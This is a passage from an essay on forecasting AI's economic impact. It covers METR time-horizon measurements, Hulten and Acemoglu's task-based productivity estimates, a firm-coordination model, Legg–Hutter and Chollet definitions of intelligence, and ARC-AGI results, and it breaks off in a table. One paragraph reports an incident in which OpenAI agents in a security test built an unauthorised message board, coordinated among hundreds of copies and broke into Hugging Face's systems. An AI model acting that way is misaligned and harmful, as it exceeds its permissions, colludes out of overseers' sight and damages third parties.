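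Evidence from inside AI companies somewhat weakens that answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both comparisons use extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and four months is a short period. But a gap that keeps widening would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a constant one.

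### Whose time counts as human time

The horizon depends as much on the people METR timed as on the AI. For the original study, professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. They averaged about five years' experience but usually had no prior knowledge of the particular task. On some real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it.

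Witkin concludes that METR's human completion times are much too long and therefore make models look more capable than they are. He adds that METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task received a speed bonus, so most people may have earned more by working slowly.

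METR agrees that its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who hasn't seen the project. The figures are still useful, but a firm can't assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Errors in human completion times matter less for the trend if they are proportionally the same for tasks of every length. If every time is ten times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time does not change. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so correcting it would delay any predicted milestone by about 23 months at the original doubling time and by 12 months at the newest one.

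Witkin argues that the errors vary with task length. An expert has little room to be faster at a three-second task but might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour. Correcting the times would then shorten the long tasks more than the short ones and make progress look slower. METR replies that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so an error of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time.

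METR is right that modest errors in its task times would have little effect on the doubling time, but errors as large as the gap between its contractors and its own engineers would matter if they affected only long tasks. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but became steadily more inflated, until they were ten times too long for the longest, the real range would be a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. That is three factors of ten instead of four, so progress across the whole range would involve three quarters as many doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 9.3 months. If the longest times were only 50% too long, it would become about 7.3 months.

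*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a range of such problems by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one other possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could distort the doubling time and make progress look slower than it is, the opposite of the error that worries Witkin.

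### Choosing the curve

METR could have fitted a different curve to the same results. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its method that had made the curves slightly too shallow, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

The logistic curve is also sensitive to failures on very short tasks. It predicts almost certain success on them, so an occasional failure flattens the whole curve. To demonstrate this, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

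METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The human times are also noisy, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. Most of these results stay within the published confidence intervals, partly because the intervals are so wide.

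### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

All of these curves use human time to indicate how difficult a task is for AI. METR's formula makes the stronger assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function, f(log₂ t), which can rise at varying rates but never fall. In one version they also used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test takers' ability and test difficulty together from a table of scores. In that model, a task that most AIs fail tends to have a high difficulty even if people do it quickly. The researchers could then compare a task's difficulty for AI with the time people take to do it.

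Task length and difficulty for the AIs rise together almost in a straight line over most of the range, but the line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a 25-minute task was on average hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

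Part of the reason may be how people spent their time. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This would make a task longer for people without making it much harder for an AI.

The flexible curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly coincide. The finding therefore changes the interpretation of past progress more than the estimates of recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

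The relationship between task length and difficulty matters more for predicting future progress. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the present set should follow the same straight line. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, where difficulty barely rises with length, a small improvement in AI could extend the horizon from a week to a month very quickly. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, the horizon could stall while AI continues to improve.

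### From a week to a month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Newer results would bring the date forward. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of 40 hours at its release in September 2026, reaching 167 hours would take about 2.1 more doublings. That would happen by spring 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by late 2027 with a doubling time of seven months.

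The bridging assumption behind these dates has three parts. Progress has to continue at the same rate, which depends on money, computing power and research. The time a task takes people has to keep tracking how difficult it is for AI, beyond the range where this relationship has been checked. And the month-long tasks on such a scale have to resemble the month-long projects employers care about.

The meaning of a month-long task is the least clear part, because METR's tasks don't show what one would be. They are all self-contained, while most projects that occupy people for months involve working with others. A METR author, describing the limits of the method, asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or would have to do the job completely alone. The author thinks this question has no right answer, because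 none of the tasks involves an exchange with a person over several turns.

A theory could help with the second part if it explained why longer tasks are harder for AI. One simple explanation is that an AI runs the same risk of a fatal mistake for every hour the task would take a human. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. With a four-hour horizon, it would succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks and only 6% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 77% and 23% in the earlier example. Its 80% horizon would be about 77 minutes, roughly a third of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth. METR's published ratios are evidence against this explanation, but they can't rule it out because they depend heavily on how failures at very short tasks affect the curve.

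Within the range of tasks that METR has tested, its curve only summarizes results and, like the early thermometers, doesn't rely on this explanation or any other. Extending the curve to a month means predicting success on tasks that nobody has tried, on the assumption that length will keep making tasks harder in the same way. That assumption serves partly as a theory, but at most a small one about what makes software tasks difficult. It can't explain why an AI that can complete a week's worth of programming has trouble making coffee, so it gives forecasters no basis for extending the trend from programming to the rest of the economy.

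Some forecasters also argue on theoretical grounds that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AGI could complete tasks of any length and would therefore have an infinite horizon. The METR author considers this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how strong the effect would be. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changing the one parameter that represents this effect can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The forecast otherwise starts from task results, but it depends heavily on this belief about general intelligence.

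Testing longer tasks is the most direct way to check the smaller assumption, and METR's November update did this for tasks of around a week. The exponential trend continued, although the human times for the added tasks were again estimates. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks would take about 15,000 hours, six times as much human work as the original study used, so METR would probably have to estimate most of those times too.

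## Economic predictions built from tasks

Economists who predict the effects of AI also start from particular tasks, and they usually add them up to reach a prediction for the whole economy. In the task model of production, output comes from a long list of tasks, and firms give each one to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. A bank that issues mortgages has to collect documents, check incomes, value houses and talk to applicants. If software becomes cheaper than workers for checking incomes, the bank automates that task and keeps people on the others.

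In this model, automation displaces workers from tasks they used to do but also raises productivity, and new tasks can increase the demand for labor, as Ruan explains in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). The model contains only what each task costs when a person does it and when a machine does it. It includes no measure of intelligence, so an economist can leave open whether the machine is a spreadsheet or an AGI.

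### From task savings to national productivity

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 converts savings on tasks into a figure for the whole economy. That figure is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labor or capital. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) gives the theorem in this form:

growth of T = Σ (Mᵢ / Y) × γᵢ

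Here T is total factor productivity, γᵢ is the rate at which productivity improves in industry i, and Mᵢ / Y is the industry's size relative to total output. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 1/5 × 10% = 2%.

The same reasoning works for tasks. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, it frees 1% of the economy's resources for other uses. For AI, then,

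productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving,

where each task counts in proportion to its cost. An economist doesn't have to trace how cheaper tax preparation affects restaurants or shipping, because for small changes in a competitive economy the cost shares already reflect those connections.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this formula to argue that AI would have modest effects over the following decade. The calculation, published as Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), has four inputs:

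- AI could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages.
- Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years.
- AI would save an average of 27% of the labor cost of those tasks.
- Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%.

The first two inputs give the share of tasks affected, 20% × 23% ≈ 4.6%. The gain is therefore

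0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, on the grounds that the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. The effect on GDP came out somewhat larger, at around 1%, because higher productivity encourages investment.

This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The 27% saving came from experiments with early chatbots, in which professionals wrote short documents and customer-support workers received suggested replies. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. None of the inputs describes an agent that can finish a week of programming. Acemoglu also stated that the method works only if AI affects the economy by making tasks cheaper. Karnofsky's scientific route to transformation, in which AI speeds up invention, doesn't meet that condition.

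Economists still use the formula with newer numbers, so it matters where the numbers come from.

### Exposure scores and usage data

Estimates of the share of work that AI could affect usually come from exposure scores. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors used a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this rule. About 15% of tasks qualified with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% did when the raters also allowed for software that might be built on top of one.

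The gap between 15% and 56% reflects what the raters imagined such software could do, which no one had measured. The calculation therefore starts from an informal view of machine ability, although the final formula has no term for intelligence. Ruan points out that exposure is only a technological possibility and doesn't predict whether firms will adopt AI or whether anyone will lose a job.

Usage data replace some of this imagination with observation. For the first Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025, Anthropic matched about a million anonymized conversations with its Claude models to the same government database. In roughly 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks, and software work accounted for the largest share of conversations. But the index covers only one company's customers, and a conversation doesn't reveal the user's job, so a student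 who asks for help with a program can't be distinguished from a professional programmer.

In November 2025 Anthropic used 100,000 conversations to estimate the time savings as well. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without help, and the average saving was about 80%. Using Hulten's theorem, Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. This method omits the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends, which could be most of the work on a legal contract. Benchmarks built from paid work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, could also be used to estimate the savings.

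### Acemoglu's calculation with larger inputs

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran Acemoglu's calculation with results from an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time people needed for these tasks by 8%. Projecting this five years ahead gave an average productivity boost of 175%, which replaced Acemoglu's 27% in the calculation.

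The two percentages aren't comparable. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% produces 2.75 times as much per hour, so each task takes 1/2.75 = 36% of the original time, a saving of 64%. The difference hardly matters for small improvements, since a 10% boost is a 9% saving, but only a boost can exceed 100%. The formula as Acemoglu used it requires the saving.

The table starts with Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time. The 50% exposure figure is within Eloundou's higher range, but the assumption that companies would find 60% of exposed tasks worth automating is only an illustration. Labor is still a little over half of costs, so a 64% saving on labor is about 34% of the total cost.

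| Inputs | Tasks affected | Average saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Labor saving raised to 64% | 4.6% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Profitable share also raised to 60% | 12% | 34% | 4.1% |
| Exposed share also raised to 50% | 30% | 34% | 10% |

The last row is about fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate, or about 1% a year. That would be a large gain by ordinary standards, but it is far below the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. The three changes contribute about equally to the increase. No test of AI performance can show how much exposed work companies will find profitable to automate.

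### Where the approximation fails

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose AI halved the cost of every task in the economy. The same resources would produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the formula multiplies the affected tasks' share of the economy (100%) by the cost saving (50%) and gives a gain of only 50%. It can't give a gain above 100%, so it is unsuitable for forecasting radical change.

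Tasks also depend on one another. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still needs client meetings, reviews and court dates. Suppose drafting takes half of the lawyer's time and every case needs the same mix of work. If drafting becomes ten times as fast, a case takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so the lawyer can handle 1.82 times as many cases, or twice as many if drafting becomes instant.

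The theorem's approximation is inaccurate here because the weights change. After the tenfold improvement, drafting takes up 9% of the lawyer's time instead of 50%, so further improvements to drafting would increase output much less. An economist who kept the 50% weight and compounded the growth in drafting productivity would predict √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many cases. An economist who multiplied the initial weight by the 90% saving in drafting time would predict 1.45 times as many. The true figure is 1.82, so the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the gain, depending on how the economist applies it.

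Estimates for scientific research follow the same pattern. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the non-physical work, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where experiments would still take time. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the lawyer example, these limits would mean that about 7% of the work remained slow in computer science and statistics, and a quarter to a third in chemistry and biology.

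With bottlenecks of this kind, most of the gain comes from automating the last of the work. If AI makes 90% of the work instant, output can rise tenfold, and if it makes 99% instant, a hundredfold. A forecast of transformation therefore depends heavily on the last few percent of tasks, which are hardest for AI. Current savings on drafting and customer support are weak evidence about those tasks.

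### Whether human tasks have an upper limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, center their model on the last tasks left to humans. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, human work consists of small tasks that differ in complexity, and technical progress lets machines do increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and capital accumulation, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

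The outcome depends on how complexity is distributed across tasks. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are extremely complex, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh add that wages can fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than capital accumulates. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, points out that people keep their share of income in the "business as usual" scenario because the model sets no limit on how complex tasks can be.

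A simplified example shows why a ceiling on the complexity of human tasks is hard to detect in advance. Suppose that the most complex task machines can do doubles in complexity every year, and that each doubling automates 7% of the remaining tasks. After nine years people still do about half the tasks, and without a ceiling the slow decline continues indefinitely. Suppose instead that no human task is more complex than the level machines reach in the tenth year. Even accurate data on tasks and wages from the first nine years would not distinguish this case from the first, but in the tenth year there would be no human work left.

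The argument for a ceiling is fairly strong, since human brains and careers are finite, but it doesn't establish that the ceiling is close. Tasks near the ceiling might also be so rare, or so expensive to automate, that it has no visible effect on wages for decades. To choose between the scenarios, a forecaster needs something very close to a view about intelligence, because they must judge what people can do that machines can't yet do, and whether it differs in kind or only in degree from the tasks machines have already taken over.

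Korinek and Suh's model also needs a scale of complexity that ranks tasks in the order machines will master them. METR's task lengths, though an obvious candidate, can't give that order on their own because time horizons differ too much between fields.

### Competence and coordination

In the task model, output does not depend on how firms organize the work. Two workers in one company produce the same as two workers in separate companies if they do the same tasks. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) drop this assumption in *Organizing Intelligence*. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but argue that economic activity depends on organizations, so tests of one AI working alone measure the wrong thing.

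Their model separates competence, which is skill at particular kinds of work such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In their worked example, a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination c has

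output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1).

The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The last term represents the friction of meetings, handoffs and conflicting aims, which keeps growing as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

m* = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

workers. With c = 0.75, the value for most people in the example, the best size is six. It rises to about 17 at c = 0.9 and to 174 at c = 0.99. At c = 1 the limit disappears, and above it a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call an AI above this threshold "supercooperative," and one that exceeds every human at every kind of work "supercompetent."

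The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which penalizes weakness in either, so each specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would be more competent than any of these people individually but less competent than the team. The coordinators score 1 at both skills, the worst individual result in the economy, yet they earn 2.41, nearly ten times what they could earn outside it, because they make everyone around them more productive.

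Imas and colleagues then add AI that firms can copy at a fixed cost. When the AI only matches the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, a change that would not show up in employment data. Making the AI supercompetent lowers wages much further, but AI firms still work best with about seven copies. When coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any sufficiently large market.

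Two further calculations in the paper, on how quickly people lose work, complicate the claim that sudden change comes from coordination. In one, AI coordination rises while its skills stay fixed. All twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of the threshold at 1, because AI-only firms have become cheaper than human ones. In the other, coordination stays fixed and the AI's skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. Specialists' employment in the mixed firm falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero. Imas and colleagues call this gradual, but it is gradual only in relation to skill. If developers improved the AI's skills by 10% in a month, those workers would lose their jobs within that month.

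The evidence on how well real AI agents coordinate is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and co-authors in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, and another by Kim and co-authors in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70%. Both studies used models that are now old. In September 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents.

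Imas and colleagues also count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a breakdown of coordination. OpenAI agents in a security test built a message board without permission and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Instead of doing their assigned work, hundreds of supposedly isolated programs found one another, shared information and acted together, which suggests considerable ability to coordinate, though toward the wrong goal. The paper's definition combines communication and shared aims into one number, so it can't represent agents that are good at the first and bad at the second.

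Imas wrote in a November 2026 post that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives this as the reason that results for single AIs are misleading about economic change. The claim seems right for the measures that forecasters use most, including METR's time horizon, which records what one agent can do with one task. A tester could measure coordination by giving the same large project to teams of different sizes. If 10 agents complete 20 units of work a day and 100 agents complete 150, a tenfold increase in team size has raised output 7.5-fold, and these agents are still below the threshold.

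The model's equations don't depend on the definition of intelligence at the start of the paper. The model does require a judgment about whether coordination improves separately from competence. Imas and colleagues let the two vary independently. If the same advances produce both in practice, ordinary benchmarks are indirect evidence about coordination, and a forecaster has less reason to wait for new tests.

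The model's numbers are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. They add that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition among AI providers might keep one giant firm from ever appearing.

### Adoption and the entry of new firms

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that forecasters put too much weight on capability of any kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but people and institutions take years or decades to change their habits, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had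 redesigned their buildings around electric power and retrained their workers to use it.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, makes a similar argument. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) writes that intelligence is "an input to economic growth, not a measure of it," and that better models without wider use would be like a railroad to nowhere. He proposes matching the level of intelligence to each task, since the most capable model isn't always worth its price. His argument also describes Microsoft's business, which earns money by helping companies use AI.

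Early data on chatbots fit the argument. Ruan cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found that workers took up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years. These workers were using chatbots within unchanged jobs, much as a factory might install a new motor but keep its old floor plan.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may not need existing firms to change. Unlike electric motors, AI agents that could run most of a business could staff a new one designed around them from the start, and customers would only need to switch suppliers. In the model by Imas and colleagues, sudden job losses happen this way, as new AI firms undercut human firms that never adopted AI. AI companies can also use their own systems for research without waiting for other industries to adopt them.

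New firms would still need licenses, premises and customers' trust, so the reply is much stronger for software and remote services than for hospitals or construction. It also assumes that agents can run an organization, the ability for which current evidence is weakest. As long as agents coordinate badly, AI has to reach the economy mostly through existing firms, at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If coordination improves enough, historical rates of adoption become a poor guide. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on what AI can do, and a forecaster can't settle it by looking at how electricity spread.

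### What productivity and labor-share figures can show

Official statistics don't yet show that AI has transformed the economy. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, when AI improved greatly.

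The figure is compatible with different effects, because no statistic records how fast productivity would have grown without AI. AI added almost nothing if productivity would have grown by 2% anyway, but about as much as the largest estimate in the table above if it would have grown by 1%. Acemoglu's original estimate, at less than 0.07% a year, would be too small to detect in either case. The economist Jason Furman sees early evidence of a small productivity gain from AI but considers it debatable, EconoTimes reports. He finds it much clearer that spending on data centers and rising share prices have increased demand. Data center construction can raise GDP before the computers inside raise productivity.

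Slow growth now is weak evidence about the future for another reason. Ruan describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which companies first spend heavily on reorganization and training that official output figures largely miss, so measured gains arrive late. The history of computers and electricity makes this plausible. But a forecaster who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing years should say by what date the gains have to appear, because otherwise the explanation fits any result.

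Labor's share of income has moved more. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The task model predicts such a decline when machines take over work. The decline also fits the expectation in Imas's post that AI will affect wages before employment or market structure.

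Still, the share can fall when profits rise for reasons unrelated to automation, or even while wages are rising. It also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Crossing 50% has no special economic meaning, and the share is still far above the 20% that a forecaster might use as one sign of transformation.

Studies that compare occupations or places can identify causes better than national totals can, but they don't yet agree. Of those Ruan reviews, Albanesi and co-authors found that European occupations more exposed to AI had gained jobs, while Bonfiglioli and co-authors found that AI adoption had reduced employment in American local labor markets. Both results could be correct, because the European data end before generative AI, and the first study measured exposure to AI while the second measured adoption. Neither study covers AI agents that can work for days without help.

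## The case for a theory of intelligence

Records of completed tasks cover only what AI has already tried, so they can't show whether the work people still do differs in kind from the work machines have taken over. To predict which untried tasks AI will manage next, a forecaster needs an account of what those tasks have in common with the solved ones, which is at least the beginning of a theory of intelligence.

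Human abilities suggest that a theory of intelligence would have something to explain. People can learn to sail, prove theorems and run companies, although evolution selected for none of these skills. Chimpanzees have closely related brains but can learn none of them. Something in the human brain apparently helps with all three. A forecaster who knew what it was could look for it in a machine without waiting to see how the machine performed on each task.

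Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, adds an economic argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He argues that most of the future gains from AI should come from tasks that AI can't yet do, and that there is no trend in performance on those tasks to extrapolate. If every model scores 0% on a robotics test for five years, extrapolating from those scores predicts 0% for the next model, even if it goes on to score 40%. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI already does with some competence.

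As evidence, Erdil cites forecasts that failed because they assumed future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody had written rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, shortly before developers built programs that write and draw. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities included neither programming nor mathematics.

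These examples also count against theories. Frey and Osborne relied on an explanation of how computers work, not just on a trend, and the explanation was wrong. A theory improves a forecast only if it is roughly right, so forecasters need a way to test it.

### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had also compiled the survey of more than seventy definitions, condensed them into one. Intelligence, they proposed, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

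Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E.

- **π** is the agent, described by the action it takes after any given history of events.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
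- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit program about one millionth. A chess program earns a high reward in one environment and little elsewhere, so its total is low. The formula resembles the average over tasks that Dhar and colleagues recommend, except that it covers every computable task and gives simpler ones more weight.

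Nobody can calculate this number. To find the shortest program for an environment, a tester would have to run all the shorter candidates, and some of them never stop. Turing proved that no general method can identify in advance which ones won't stop. A tester may therefore have a short program without knowing whether a shorter one exists. Practical versions use a limited sample of environments. One is the "anytime" test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which can test agents of very different abilities and speeds. It is the test with computer-generated environments in the AGI Society's comparison.

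The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine, and sampling doesn't solve this problem. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a trading game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the trading game takes 20, A scores about 0.00088 and B about 0.00029. In a language with ready-made commands for trading, the maze might take 20 bits and the trading game 10. A would then score about 0.00020 and B about 0.00078.

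Changing the language alters all program lengths by no more than a fixed number of bits. That bound is enough for many purposes in the theory of computation, but the fixed number can be much larger than ten, and ten bits already change a weight a thousandfold. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes, so even an agent that always repeats the same action could score near the maximum.

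Forecasters would gain little even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. Agents with the same total score can succeed in quite different environments, so forecasters can't tell from the total which untried tasks an agent could do. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence exactly but did not explain what produces it.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, objected in 2019 that measures of performance can't distinguish a system that works out a solution from one whose developers supplied it. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

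intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system has practiced on. Suppose two programs learn to win 80% of their matches in a new card game, one after 100 matches and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but if both started with priors worth 100 matches, the denominators (priors plus experience) are 200 and 1,000,100, so the faster learner is about 5,000 times as intelligent by this measure.

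According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet argues that researchers' focus on building ever larger models blurred the line between memorized skills and general intelligence. A model that has read millions of solved exam questions can pass an exam without being able to learn an unfamiliar job. If Chollet is right, a forecaster should look less at how many tasks AI can do and more at how quickly it learns new ones.

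The full formula shares some of the problems of Legg and Hutter's, because both rely on the lengths of shortest programs. It is also hard to say how much prior knowledge a language model has after training on trillions of words. Chollet's practical answer was a test meant to require as little prior knowledge as possible.

### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and they vary from puzzle to puzzle so that memorized answers should help little.

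For several years the results supported Chollet. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, developers then scaled up basic language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but by early 2024 the best score was still around 34%. The best score rose to 55.5% in that year's competition. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored higher still, at roughly $2,000 per puzzle, as TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) recounts.

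ARC Prize responded with harder puzzles. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 scored 24%, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85% a year later and that the winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game, which allows a direct comparison with people.

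For each level, the benchmark compares the number of actions the AI takes with the median for people who completed it. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more in the overall score. An AI that finished every level but took 20 times as many actions as people on each would score only 0.25%, so a score near zero can reflect slow learning as well as complete failure.

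The score also depends on the harness, the software that determines what information a model receives and retains. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The launch figure below comes from ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the May figure from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

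| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier AI at launch | 0.26% | – |
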